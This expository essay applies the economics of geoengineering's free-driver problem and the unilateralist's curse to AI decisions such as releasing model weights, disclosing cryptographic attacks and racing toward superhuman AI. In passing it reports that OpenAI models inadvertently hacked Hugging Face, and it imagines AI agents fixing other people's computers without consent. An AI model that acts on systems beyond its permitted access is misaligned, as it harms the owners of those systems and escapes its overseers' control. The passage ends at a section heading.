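# Unilateral Deployment of World-Altering AI Interventions and the Free-Driver Problem

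## One actor, a cheap intervention, effects on everyone

Unilateral deployment happens when one state, company or group carries out an intervention that affects everyone, without first getting the others' agreement. Most of the theory comes from economists who study solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. They call the actor who wants the most of such an intervention the free driver. If the intervention is cheap, that actor can set its level for everyone. AI developers now face decisions with some of the same features.

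On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, working separately and testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The firms reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer "post-quantum" standards rest on different mathematics. Still, either firm could have published its findings. Publication would have cost almost nothing, exposed everyone who still relies on the affected methods, and been impossible to reverse. Neither the other firm nor the people whose messages and money the cryptography protects could have vetoed it.

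Four conditions together define the problem. First, one actor can afford the intervention without partners because its own expected benefit exceeds the whole cost. Second, nobody can opt out of the effects. Third, people disagree about how much of the intervention they want, if any, so the same act helps some and harms others. (Something that everyone must share, and that is good for some and bad for others depending on how much there is, is called a public good-or-bad, or "gob".) Fourth, the act is hard to undo. The problem is less severe if any one of these conditions is missing. An expensive intervention needs partners, who can refuse. If people can opt out, as they can with a new phone, the enthusiasts can go ahead without affecting the rest. If everyone wants the same amount, whoever supplies it benefits the others too. If the act is reversible, the others at least have time to object.

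### The free rider and the free driver

The free-driver problem is the reverse of the better-known free-rider problem, in which an actor benefits from a costly shared good without paying for it. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is the usual example of free riding. Each country bears the cost of its own cuts while the whole world benefits, so each has a reason to wait for the others, and the world cuts too little. With a free driver, acting costs so little that whoever wants the result most has no reason to wait. That actor goes ahead and does more than is best for the group, and everyone has to live with the amount it chose.

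*A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015), which formally models the overshoot, describes the free-rider and free-driver problems as near-opposites that the world has to confront together. A treaty on emissions must divide up expensive sacrifices, while a treaty on a cheap intervention must settle who may decide on its use. Weitzman hoped the second kind of treaty might be easier to reach because there are no large costs to share.

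AI has both a free-rider problem and a free-driver problem. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues treat safety as a free-rider problem: a company pays for its own safety measures but others share the benefit, so companies and states may invest too little. But more investment by everybody else would not stop a developer from releasing something the rest of the world did not want. The same company can free-ride on other people's safety research and still act as a free driver when it deploys.

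### Why solar geoengineering became the standard example

The most studied method would put sulfur dioxide or a similar gas into the stratosphere, above most weather. There the gas would turn into fine particles that block about one percent of incoming sunlight. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect, and the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines lowered the Earth's surface temperature by about half a degree Celsius. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification*, a briefing from Britain's academy of sciences, estimates that keeping the planet about 1°C cooler would take roughly a Pinatubo's worth of sulfur dioxide every year, because the particles soon fall out. The method would not remove greenhouse gases, so the oceans would keep acidifying. Average rainfall would drop, and a single party working in one hemisphere could disturb the climate of regions far from its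 aircraft.

The low cost of geoengineering caught economists' attention. Schelling (1996), in *The economic diplomacy of geoengineering*, pointed out that such a programme would not depend on changing the behaviour of whole populations or on every country taking part, so an exceedingly complicated regulatory problem might become a familiar negotiation over what to do, how much of it to do, and who pays. Barrett (2007), in *The Incredible Economics of Geoengineering*, drew a less comfortable conclusion from the same low cost and expressed the incentive in symbols. Let C be the cost of the project and Bᵢ the benefit to country i, with B₁ the largest benefit.

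- If B₁ > C, somebody will very probably try it. The one who does need not be country 1, since any country whose own benefit exceeds C would act if all the others held back.
- If C > B₁, no country gains by acting alone, but a group of countries does if their benefits together exceed C. Doing nothing is then also a stable outcome, because no single country can improve its position by moving first.

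Barrett's own figures show how much depends on C. He cited cost estimates of $1 billion and $8 billion a year, and put the United States' losses from climate change at about $2.5 billion a year. Counting only the climate damage it avoids, the United States would come out ahead by acting alone at the lower cost but would need partners at the higher one.

Weitzman thought that any determined country with even a medium-sized economy could put up a sunshade "if unopposed". But deployment takes equipment and the power to withstand opposition, as well as money. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, put the cost in the tens of billions of dollars a year, which major economies and perhaps the richest individuals could pay. In the extreme case they examined, 1°C of cooling by mid-century, deployment would need a hundred or more specialised high-altitude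 aircraft, which do not exist. Only ten states have the industry to develop them, and aerospace companies depend so heavily on their governments that they would be unlikely to build such a fleet against official wishes. Of the ten, only the United States and China have the power to continue against strong opposition. Horton and colleagues think it is impossible to know in the abstract whether either could stop the other. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a similar conclusion, that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the planet's temperature. SRM360, an information service on the subject, adds that even powerful countries would face constraints that weaken their reasons to act alone.

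A sunshade would be easy to abandon after an early trial but harder to abandon once the world had relied on it for fifty years. Barrett counted its short life as a safeguard because, barring some irreversible change, its effects, including the bad ones, would fade once the experiment stopped. But the warming that the particles had hidden would also return, within one or two decades according to the Royal Society, and if there was a lot of it, the speed of the change would itself do damage.

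Barrett's remaining question was who should decide, and he looked for precedents. The twenty member states of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and four partner countries chose among themselves to build the Large Hadron Collider. Some physicists had raised a remote chance that it could destroy the Earth. A safety review found "no basis for any conceivable threat", though nobody could calculate the odds with certainty. Many more countries took part in deciding what to do with the last known stocks of smallpox virus. The World Health Organization polled its 190 members in 1998, and 74 of those that replied wanted the stocks destroyed. Russia wanted to keep its samples, the United States soon came to the same view, and the members agreed by acclamation to let both keep them for research. Barrett valued the consensus, though it was also the outcome that the two countries holding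 the virus wanted. He judged geoengineering, which had no institution in charge, to be closer to the collider. The cryptographic findings of December 2026 also look closer to the collider, because two companies and one government worked out what to disclose.

### Three reasons for acting alone

Discussions of unilateral action often conflate the different reasons actors have for going ahead without the others. Sometimes the actors want different things. Barrett cites estimates that Russia, China and Canada would gain from gradual warming during this century, while Weitzman imagines Bangladesh threatened by rising water. Those countries could agree on every scientific fact and still want different temperatures. Further research would not settle that disagreement, but compensation might, or a rule for how much weight each country's wishes get.

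In other cases the parties share a goal but read the evidence differently. The physicists who built the collider and the people who worried about it all wanted the Earth to survive, but they disagreed about how far to trust theories that no one had tested at those energies. When any member of such a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Pooling evidence can help in these cases, since nobody has to give up anything they want.

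An actor may also go ahead because it expects a rival to, even if it would prefer that nobody did. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes this pressure in AI development, where each party in effect chooses between holding back and pressing on, and when one speeds up, the rest must follow or lose ground. The paper counts laboratories, universities, companies that deploy AI and whole states among the players, but acknowledges that the same payoffs may not apply to all of them. A company afraid of losing customers would need very different reassurance from a government afraid of losing a war. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, sees a related motive in geoengineering, where states and private firms increasingly seem to want a strategic advantage.

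Two questions help tell these motives apart. Would the actor still go ahead if it were certain every rival would hold back? If not, it is acting out of fear. Would it still go ahead once everyone had shared their evidence and agreed on the facts? If not, it is acting on a judgment the others do not share. If both answers are yes, the actor wants something different from the others.

In practice these motives are mixed, and an argument based on fear may justify less than it seems to. Anthropic and OpenAI defend their cryptographic research partly by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who holds that slowing legitimate work will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a fair reason to look for weaknesses and replace the affected systems early, but it does not justify publishing an attack before the repairs are complete, because adversaries would then no longer have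 to discover it themselves.

### Which AI interventions fit

Schelling, Barrett and Weitzman were writing about the climate, and applying the four conditions to AI is an inference from their work. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, made an early attempt at something similar, using a classification from Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*. The book separates goods that one capable country can supply for everybody, such as defence against asteroids, from goods that exist only while every country refrains from something, such as the non-use of nuclear weapons. Geoengineering belongs to the first group. AI Impacts also put the technical work of making a superhuman AI safe in that group, but put protection against a country seizing the benefits for itself in the second. Which group an intervention belongs to depends on whether countries agree that it is beneficial. Once some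 countries regard a sunshade as a harm, the shared good they want is for the others to refrain from deploying one.

AI-related interventions fall into four classes, and they meet the conditions unevenly.

| Intervention | Can one actor afford it? | Can others opt out? | Do people disagree about it? | Can anyone undo it? | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a capability, such as model weights or a mathematical attack | Yes, if it already holds the capability | Only by replacing whatever the release exposes | Yes, mainly over whether and when | No | Yes |
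| AI acting on other people's systems | Yes | Partly | Yes | Often, at a cost | Yes, but not as a deliberate worldwide act |
| Physical interventions that AI makes cheaper | Depends on the equipment | No | Yes | Varies | Hypothetical |
| Building and using AI far beyond human ability | A few firms and states might | No | Yes | Perhaps not | Hypothetical |

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces and that make a model work. Anyone can then copy and run the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A mathematical attack spreads in the same way, though its effects depend on what it breaks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) made public an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, that affected no system in use. People can escape a broken cipher by moving to a sound one, but this is slow; Anthropic and OpenAI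 are hurrying and still expect their own move to last into the first half of 2027. Training a leading model costs a great deal and releasing it costs almost nothing, so the possible free drivers are the few who already hold such a model, plus anyone who steals one. A release is also close to all or nothing, whereas a country can choose how much sulfur to inject, so results about how far a free driver overshoots should carry over less well than results about whether anyone acts at all.

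The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The accident shows that AI systems can act on computers that belong to someone else, though it was not free driving because nobody chose it. A company might do so deliberately by sending AI agents to repair insecure computers around the world without asking the owners. Many owners would be grateful, but others would call it an attack. This case remains hypothetical and would meet the conditions only loosely, because machines off the network would be unaffected and owners could restore many of the rest, though they could not make stolen data secret again.

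AI might also lower the price of physical interventions, such as a sunshade or an organism engineered to spread a gene through a wild population. In Barrett's terms, C would fall, and more actors' own benefit would exceed it. Yet design is only part of the cost. According to Horton and colleagues, a sunshade also requires an aircraft industry, secure airbases in the tropics or subtropics, and political strength, none of which better software directly supplies. The Royal Society cites estimates that the equipment and infrastructure alone might take a decade or more. A biological release needs far less hardware, so cheaper design would probably matter more there.

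AI far beyond human ability would meet three of the conditions more fully than any sunshade. According to AI Impacts, the first such system, or the people in control of it, might gain unprecedented power to shape the world. No one could opt out of that, people would disagree about how to use the power, and if it went badly there might be nobody left who could reverse it. Calling such a system cheap is a stretch, so the test is whether one company or state could pay for it without partners and would think the prize worth the price. A sunshade would also cool the country that paid for it and its rivals alike, while the builder of such an AI might keep most of the gains. AI Impacts expected that fear of a rival's lead could set off a race in which governments put speed ahead of safety. A free driver in the economists' sense acts because it wants more of a shared thing than the others do, whether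 or not it has a rival to fear. An account of AI based on that motive alone would miss much of the reason to hurry.

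## Theory: the actor who wants the most sets the level for all

In Weitzman's standard model of free driving, nations differ only in how much of the intervention they want, and supplying it costs them nothing.

### The model

Let xᵢ be the level of the intervention that nation i likes best, measured for instance as a quantity of sulfur in the stratosphere, and let y be the level that the world actually gets. Each citizen of nation i then loses

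- λ(y − xᵢ) if the level is too high for them, and
- (1 − λ)(xᵢ − y) if it is too low.

The parameter λ (lambda), which lies between 0 and 1, measures how bad an excess is compared with a shortfall. At λ = 3/4, one unit too much does three times as much harm as one unit too little. Weitzman took the idea from criminal trials, where convicting an innocent person is a worse mistake than acquitting a guilty one. He sets λ above one half because too much geoengineering seemed more dangerous to him than too little, though he allows that the opposite would be true in some scenarios.

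Now suppose that each nation can add as much as it likes and that nobody can take anything out. Any nation whose xᵢ is above the current level will add more, so y rises to the highest xᵢ. No nation can then do better by changing only its own contribution, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. The result does not depend on λ, and the free driver will raise the level to its own xᵢ however badly the excess hurts the others.

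To find the best level for the world, Weitzman adds up everybody's losses and looks for the y that makes the total smallest. Consider a slight increase in y. People who already have enough lose at the rate λ, and people who still want more gain at the rate 1 − λ. If F(y) is the share of the world's people whose preferred level is y or lower, the net harm is λF(y) − (1 − λ)(1 − F(y)), which simplifies to F(y) − (1 − λ). So the level should rise until the share of people who have had enough reaches 1 − λ, and then stop. In symbols, the best level y* satisfies

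F⁻(y*) ≤ 1 − λ ≤ F(y*),

where F⁻(y*) is the share of people who want strictly less than y*.

Suppose five states with equal populations want levels of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and λ is 3/4. The total losses, counting one loss per state, are as follows.

| Level | Loss from excess | Loss from shortfall | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a ban) | 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| 1 (the best level) | 0.75 | 3.25 | 4.00 |
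| 2 | 2.25 | 2.50 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 6.75 | 1.50 | 8.25 |
| 10 (the free driver's choice) | 24.75 | 0 | 24.75 |

At level 1, a fifth of the people want less and two fifths want that much or less. The value of 1 − λ is 0.25, which lies between these shares, as the formula requires. A ban does almost as well as this best level, and either leads to about a sixth of the total loss that results when the state that wants the most sets the level. The ranking would be different if the states wanted 8, 9, 10, 10 and 10, because their total loss would then be 2.25 under the free driver's choice and 11.75 under a ban.

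Weitzman proves that a level is best for the world if and only if it beats or ties every alternative under a particular voting rule. A proposal to raise the level needs at least a share λ of the votes, while a proposal to lower it needs only 1 − λ. With λ at 3/4 and five equal states, a raise needs four votes and a cut needs two. If the level is 1, the states that want 2, 4 and 10 would vote to raise it and only the state that wants 0 would vote to lower it, so either proposal would fall one vote short. If the level were 0, four states would vote to raise it to 1, and if it were 2, the two most cautious states could bring it back down to 1.

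Under this rule, the level depends on how many states want more, not on how much more they want. If the highest level any state wanted were 1,000 instead of 10, free driving would raise the level to 1,000, but the vote would still set it at 1. A state therefore cannot get its way by exaggerating what it wants.

### From the theorem to an assembly

Weitzman proposed a general assembly of countries, with votes that could be proportional to population. Raising the level of geoengineering would take three quarters of the votes, and lowering it would take one quarter. An executive arm would carry out the decisions and penalise countries that ignored them. Weitzman (2018), in *Thinking about SG*, called this body a World Climate Assembly and based the threshold on how much worse too much geoengineering is than too little. If it is two, three or four times as bad, a raise should need a majority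 of two thirds, three quarters or four fifths, respectively.

Weitzman called the idea naive both times and acknowledged its limitations. The model assumes that deployment is free and that everyone weighs excess against shortfall in exactly the same way. He said he had no strong basis for the second assumption beyond the sharp result it gives. Hardly any international votes have ever been binding, and he had no good answer to why a country would accept such a limit on its sovereignty, except to ask what the alternatives were.

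In the five-state example, the state that wants the most intervention loses nothing by acting alone and 2.25 by submitting to the assembly. The other four together lose 24.75 if it acts alone and only 1.75 under the assembly, so they could pay it 2.25 to join and still be 20.75 better off. Weitzman saw the absence of payments as an advantage, but payment is the obvious way to win over the country whose membership matters most. Payments would also give every country a reason to exaggerate how much intervention it wants, which the voting rule prevents. Without them, someone would have to compel the free driver to join, and if that were possible, there would not be much of a free-driver problem.

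The result also requires that other states cannot undo the free driver's act. Weitzman assumed this because counter-geoengineering, a technical step that cancels another actor's cooling, looked hard to do. Suppose instead that any state could reset the level at no cost. The state that wants 10 would set it to 10, the state that wants 0 would set it back to 0, and the others would reset it to the levels they want. At any level, at least four of the five states would want to change it, so it would never settle. Weitzman calls this "anarchy with an undefined outcome". A sunshade is short-lived unless renewed, but that helps the other states only if they can make its owner stop renewing it. *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means* (Parker 2018) found that a state that could credibly threaten counter-geoengineering would in effect hold a veto.

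Letting a quarter of the votes cut the level also becomes riskier the longer the sunshade stays up. Weitzman described turning the dial down as a move towards the known and less risky option, which is right at the start but less true later. *The Geoengineering Put* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) treats the warming that a sunshade hides as a debt that grows with every further tonne of carbon dioxide. In its main calibration, a sudden stop permanently lowers the economy's productivity, by 12.5 percent if carbon dioxide has by then reached 800 parts per million, and the returning heat does further damage. After some decades, an assembly with this voting rule would need a limit on how fast a minority could turn the cooling down.

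### Costs, coalitions and threats

Later work drops the assumption that deployment is free. In *Public GoBs*, Heyen and Tavoni find that free riding and free driving then occur together, and that cheaper contributions can leave the group worse off when its members want very different things. The five states suggest why. Suppose costs made the keenest state stop at 5 instead of 10. The total loss would fall from 24.75 to 11. The state would spend no more than the 1.25 it gains by going from 0 to 5, so the total including its spending would be at most 12.25. If AI makes some worldwide intervention cheaper to design or carry out, the group could therefore end up worse off.

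Ansink and Weikard (2025), in *Agreeing on public goods or bads*, are more hopeful, concluding that free driving may not be much of a concern. Their actors can push the level down as well as up, at a cost that rises steeply with effort, and can sign a binding agreement with payments between members. Their example is the return of wolves to Germany and the Netherlands, which conservationists work to encourage and sheep farmers work to prevent. In the simplest case, one actor wants a level of −1 and the other +1. Their equal efforts cancel out and the level stays at 0, where it began, so both would be better off agreeing to do nothing. With more actors, an agreement that includes everyone is usually stable, meaning that no member would gain by leaving. It breaks down only when the members are nearly identical, because then they all want the same thing and the ordinary temptation to free-ride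 returns.

Much of this optimism comes from the high cost of effort in their model. With the costs and benefits that Ansink and Weikard assume, the keenest of the five states would stop at 5 even if nobody resisted, and the level would settle at about 2.8 if all five were free to push either way. This calculation is not in their paper. But as the cost of effort falls, every state pushes harder, and as it approaches zero, their efforts grow without limit, which is Weitzman's anarchy again. The model also assumes that everyone can push back at the same cost as the free driver pushes forward. That is doubtful for a sunshade and false for published model weights, which nobody can unpublish.

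A free driver may get its way without deploying anything. Hartzmark and Shue suggest that a vulnerable country's credible threat to act alone could lead others to organise a joint deployment first. The threat works only if the others fear the deployment more than they dislike the concession and believe the country would go through with it, which is harder to believe if it would badly hurt itself too. The others can also try to lower the level that the keenest state wants, in the climate case by cutting emissions faster or paying for sea walls. If such help reduced the highest level wanted among the five states from 10 to 4, their total loss from free driving would be 6.75 instead of 24.75, before counting the cost of the help.

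Hartzmark and Shue also give some reason to doubt that too much geoengineering is always a worse mistake than too little. They find that people are better off with geoengineering than without it across a range of assumptions, even with a 0.5 percent chance each year that it stops permanently. Of the deployment rules they compared, the best is to start at once and prevent all further warming. A much higher chance of interruption, combined with heavy losses at moderate levels of carbon dioxide, can reverse the result. They stress that these numbers are poorly known, but if the numbers are roughly right, the case for a λ well above one half is weaker than Weitzman supposed.

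### Applying the model to AI

Economists do not seem to have applied the model to AI. RePEc, an index of economics research, lists several dozen works that cite Weitzman's paper. Nearly all concern the climate or the environment, and none has AI in its title. The nearest work on AI concerns free riding. Blomquist and colleagues point out that great powers may form a "privileged group", able and motivated to supply a shared good such as safety standards whether or not anybody else contributes. They add that the powers may race more if each decides alone. They do not consider a power that supplies more than the others want. Applying Weitzman's equations to AI is therefore an inference, and some parts of the model fit AI better than others.

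The model needs a level, y: a single scale, the same for everybody, on which each actor has a favourite point. "AI progress" will not do, because the same person may want much more AI in medicine and much less in surveillance. The capability of the most powerful model whose weights anyone can download is a better candidate. Everyone has to live with it, and people disagree about how high it should be. In one respect it suits the theory better than sulfur does. Sulfur from several countries adds up, whereas with open weights the strongest release largely determines what everyone can do, so the level is simply the highest that anyone has chosen. A developer can release only what it has, however. If developer i would like to release models up to level xᵢ and holds models up to level kᵢ, the world gets

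y = maxᵢ min(xᵢ, kᵢ).

Only an actor that has a strong model and wants to release it can raise this number. An enthusiast without such a model has no effect, so protecting the strongest models against theft holds y down without changing what anyone wants.

Weitzman had to assume irreversibility, but publishing weights is in fact irreversible. A vote to lower the level would therefore achieve nothing, which disables half of his voting rule and makes the order of proposals matter. Suppose the five states start at 0 and somebody proposes a jump to 1.3. The state that wants 1 would lose 0.225 at 1.3 and 0.25 at 0, so it votes yes, and the proposal passes with four votes. If the states were voting on sulfur, two of them could later lower the level to 1, but with weights they would be stuck at 1.3. An assembly that governed irreversible releases would have to raise the level in small steps and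 stop the first time a proposal fails.

Many AI decisions are yes-or-no choices, as in *The Tragedy of Productivity*. Weitzman's paper also has a yes-or-no version. Under its penalties, if a share p of people favour the act, going ahead carries a penalty of λ(1 − p) and holding back carries a penalty of (1 − λ)p, so going ahead is better only if p is larger than λ. With λ at 3/4, more than three quarters of people would have to be in favour, whereas without coordination a single supporter who can act is enough. A yes-or-no choice prevents anyone from overshooting by degrees, but it also rules out compromise, so much depends on which level is on offer. If the alternative is nothing, the five states do better to accept level 1 (a penalty of 4.00 against 4.25) but to refuse level 2 (4.75 against 4.25).

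An actor facing a yes-or-no choice can usually still choose when to act. Researchers who have found a weakness in a widely used cipher can publish it today, after the most exposed systems have moved to a safer one, or after nearly all systems have. If the level means how early the act happens, the original model applies again, with the most impatient actor as the free driver. Releasing an AI model in stages has a similar effect, because it gives the other actors options to bargain over between a ban and full release.

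Private gain changes the model more deeply. Weitzman's free driver gets only the shared effect from the intervention, but a company that releases a model may also win customers, investors or influence. Suppose the deployer earns a private gain of g for each unit it adds. Past its preferred level it earns g and loses λ per unit, so it stops at that level if g is smaller than λ and has no reason to stop if g is larger. With λ at 3/4, a gain of 0.8 per unit would make even the state that wanted none of the intervention push the level as high as it could, although the other four states would together lose 3 for every unit beyond 10. The switch is sudden only because losses in the model grow linearly. If they grew faster than the excess, private gain would raise the stopping point gradually. With either kind of loss, the free driver may be the actor with the most to earn, which need not be the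 one that wants the shared effect most. A tax that took away the gain would return that actor to its original choice.

The deployer's own exposure to the harm, however, gives it some reason for care, but only in proportion to its share of the loss. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to advanced AI in which the possible catastrophe falls equally on every player, including the one that deploys.

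The last part of the model to apply to AI is λ. The best level for the five states depends on λ, and people who disagree about AI often disagree about its value.

| λ | Votes needed to raise the level | Best level |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | One quarter | 4 |
| 1/2 | One half | 2 |
| 2/3 | Two thirds | 1 |
| 3/4 | Three quarters | 1 |
| 4/5 | Four fifths | Anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| 9/10 | Nine tenths | 0 |

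People who fear that AI could cause a permanent catastrophe will put λ close to 1. For them, Weitzman's formula can imply a moratorium, an agreement that nobody intervenes at all. People who think that delay will cause many deaths that AI-assisted medicine could have prevented may put λ below one half. The assembly cannot choose λ by voting, because it needs λ to know how many votes are enough. Weitzman hoped that countries would fix λ at a constitutional convention held before they knew who stood to gain. For AI it is probably too late for that, because the leading companies and governments already have a fair idea of whether they would gain.

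If the states keep their different values of λ, the theorem no longer holds. The best level then balances the total λ of the states that already have enough against the total (1 − λ) of the states that want more. Counting the states on each side will not find that level, and each state has a reason to overstate its fears or needs.

Actors who disagree about λ will also want different levels. Suppose two developers have the same evidence, which implies that the ideal level is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. To minimize its expected loss, each should choose the level at which the chance of having gone too far is 1 − λ, which is Weitzman's formula again with probabilities in place of population shares. The developer whose λ is 3/4 chooses 2.5, and the one whose λ is 1/4 chooses 7.5. If either can act alone, the level will be 7.5 for both.

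## Theory: well-meaning actors who judge separately act too often

If the two developers in the last example had different evidence instead of different values, they would face the unilateralist's curse. The more optimistic one would decide for both, and if that optimism were mistaken, both would regret the result. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the problem and worked out its mathematics in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

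One of their examples is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. He decided to tell nobody, and other physicists who had noticed the same thing may also have kept quiet. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, and Britain's atomic bomb project followed. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. He had meant well, but the secret could last only as long as everyone who knew it thought silence was best.

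### The arithmetic of the curse

Suppose n actors are considering the same initiative, and any one of them can carry it out. They all want it to happen only if its true value to the world, V, is positive, and V does not depend on who acts. Nobody knows V. Each actor's estimate equals V plus an independent random error, and an actor goes ahead if its estimate is positive.

Now suppose the initiative is harmful, and let p be the chance that any given actor mistakes it for a beneficial one. That actor holds back with probability 1 − p. Because the errors are independent, all n hold back with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

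1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which approaches certainty as n grows.

Suppose the true value is −1 and errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An actor wrongly goes ahead if its error is greater than 1, which happens 15.9 percent of the time. With five such actors, at least one goes ahead 57.8 percent of the time. With ten, the figure is 82.2 percent, and with twenty, 96.8 percent.

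None of these actors is biased towards action, since each is as likely to underestimate the value as to overestimate it. But the largest of five errors is 1.16 on average, which is enough to make a harm of 1 look like a slight benefit. Bostrom and colleagues contrast this with Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that if jurors are right more often than not and err independently, a larger jury's majority vote is more reliable. When anyone can act alone, however, the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, which gets further from the truth as the group grows. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item wins it and pays too much.

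Very harmful initiatives are easier to recognise. If the true value is −2, the chance that at least one of the five goes ahead is 10.9 percent, and at −3 it is below 1 percent. But these figures assume that the errors stay the same size, and the curse is worst for large harms that nobody knows how to estimate. If the errors are three times as large, a harm of 3 is as hard to recognise as a harm of 1 was before, and the chance returns to 57.8 percent.

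### How much more cautious each actor must be

The actors could correct for the curse by requiring more than a barely positive estimate. Suppose each of the five acts only if its estimate exceeds a threshold t. If the true value is −1, an actor then wrongly acts only if its error exceeds 1 + t. For the group to act wrongly no more often than a single actor would without the threshold, the probability that all five hold back must be 0.841, so each must hold back with probability 0.841^(1/5), or 0.966. On the bell curve, that corresponds to an error of 1.83, so t is about 0.83.

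The group loses little by being this cautious. If the true value is +1, at least one of the five will still clear the higher threshold 98.5 percent of the time. Other ways of deciding compare as follows under the same assumptions about errors.

| How the five decide | Chance of going ahead if the value is −1 | Chance of not going ahead if the value is +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a positive estimate acts | 57.8% | 0.01% |
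| Anyone with an estimate above 0.83 acts | 15.9% | 1.5% |
| Any two with positive estimates act together | 18.1% | 0.3% |
| One designated actor decides for all | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| All five pool their estimates and use the average | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 57.8% |

Needing even one partner removes most of the extra risk, but not all of it. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about organisations campaigning on behalf of AI systems that may have minds, describes a milder form of the curse in which any two members of a group can act together against the judgment of the rest.

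Bostrom and colleagues calculate the threshold that gives the best average result, assuming that beneficial and harmful initiatives are equally common. It is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. The threshold for four actors is stricter than the 0.83 for a larger group because it is chosen to get the best average result, not just to match a single actor's error rate on one harmful initiative.

### Three ways to conform

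Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity as a remedy. An actor who cares about the common good and could act alone should become less likely to do so, by enough to cancel the group's tendency to act too often. They describe three ways of doing this.

The actors can deliberate together. Pooling everyone's estimates gives the best results in the table, and consultation can also help each actor make fewer mistakes. In the essay on digital minds, each of ten organisations judges correctly 90 percent of the time, so there is a 65 percent chance that at least one takes a harmful step. If critical review by colleagues and outsiders cut each organisation's error rate from 10 percent to 3 percent, that chance would fall to 26 percent. These numbers are invented for illustration. But the actors must be able to find each other and talk, and talking can be dangerous. Scientists who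 have accidentally made HIV airborne cannot ask everyone affected whether to publish without revealing what they have found. People may also still disagree after hearing all the evidence.

An actor who cannot consult anybody can adjust its threshold or belief by considering what the others' silence would mean. Its choice matters only if nobody else acts, so it should ask how good the initiative is likely to be in that case. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a forum post that adapts a result about juries by Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), shows why this reasoning is difficult. Suppose five scientists could each publish a risky paper, and each one's private impression of whether publication would do good is right three times out of four. If they all follow their impressions, a scientist's choice matters only when the other four have unfavourable impressions. By the post's formula,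 the chance that publication would do good is then 1 in 28, even if this scientist's own impression is favourable, so it is better to keep quiet. But if they all reason like this, they will all keep quiet whatever their impressions. Their silence is then no evidence about the paper, and each scientist should trust a favourable impression after all.

The solution is to act on a favourable impression only some of the time. With 15 scientists, the right frequency is about 15 percent. The post's formulas imply that a harmful paper would then be published 43 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent if the scientists always acted on their impressions and less than 2 percent if they took a majority vote. One scientist alone would publish it 25 percent of the time, so rational caution makes the curse much milder but doesn't remove it. The method requires each actor to know roughly how many others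 there are, how reliable they are and how they will reason. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually manage this. The post offers slightly more hope, citing a study of federal auctions by Hendricks and colleagues (2003) in which firms allowed for the winner's curse impressively well.

Finally, actors can keep their own opinions but defer to a group procedure about what to do. Almost any procedure helps if everyone follows it. Even letting the tallest person decide would bring the error rate back to that of one actor. Bostrom and colleagues suggest more plausible procedures: obeying existing laws and customs that discourage acting alone, holding a majority vote, or, if the actors cannot communicate, imagining how such a vote would go and abiding by the result. In 1974, American microbiologists similarly agreed to stop experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material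 from different organisms, until they had discussed the dangers. The pause held until their conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

Deference requires a group whose authority the actors accept, and it is often unclear who belongs to it. A vote among those able to act leaves out everyone else who will bear the consequences. It also leaves out those who decided early that the initiative was a bad idea and so never acquired the means to pursue it, which biases the vote towards supporters. And if one of five countries wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result, the other four have reason to exclude it. If every company instead defers to its own government, the country with the most favourable view of the initiative is the most likely to permit it, and the unilateralist's curse recurs among governments. Requiring AI developers to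 obey their national regulators would therefore protect the rest of the world only if the regulators coordinated.

### When any one actor can block

The curse works in the opposite direction if an initiative needs everyone's consent, because the most pessimistic member then decides. The last row of the table shows that five well-meaning actors will block a beneficial initiative as often as they would have launched a harmful one. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. National interest explains some vetoes, but members often defend them by appealing to the common good. In 2011, the United States argued that a resolution condemning Israeli settlements would hinder peace talks.

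A unanimity rule is therefore a poor way to prevent reckless action unless the harm from acting wrongly is much greater than the benefit lost by holding back. Weitzman's assembly uses a four-out-of-five rule as a compromise. Under the assumptions in the table, this rule would let the harmful initiative through only 0.3 percent of the time but stop the beneficial one 18.1 percent of the time.

Whether a veto favours caution depends on what is being vetoed. If every leading AI developer had to consent before any of them released a powerful model, the most worried developer would decide whether the release went ahead. If the developers had agreed to a voluntary pause, any one of them could end it by resuming work, so it would last only as long as the developer least in favour of it kept to it.

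### Does history favour conformity?

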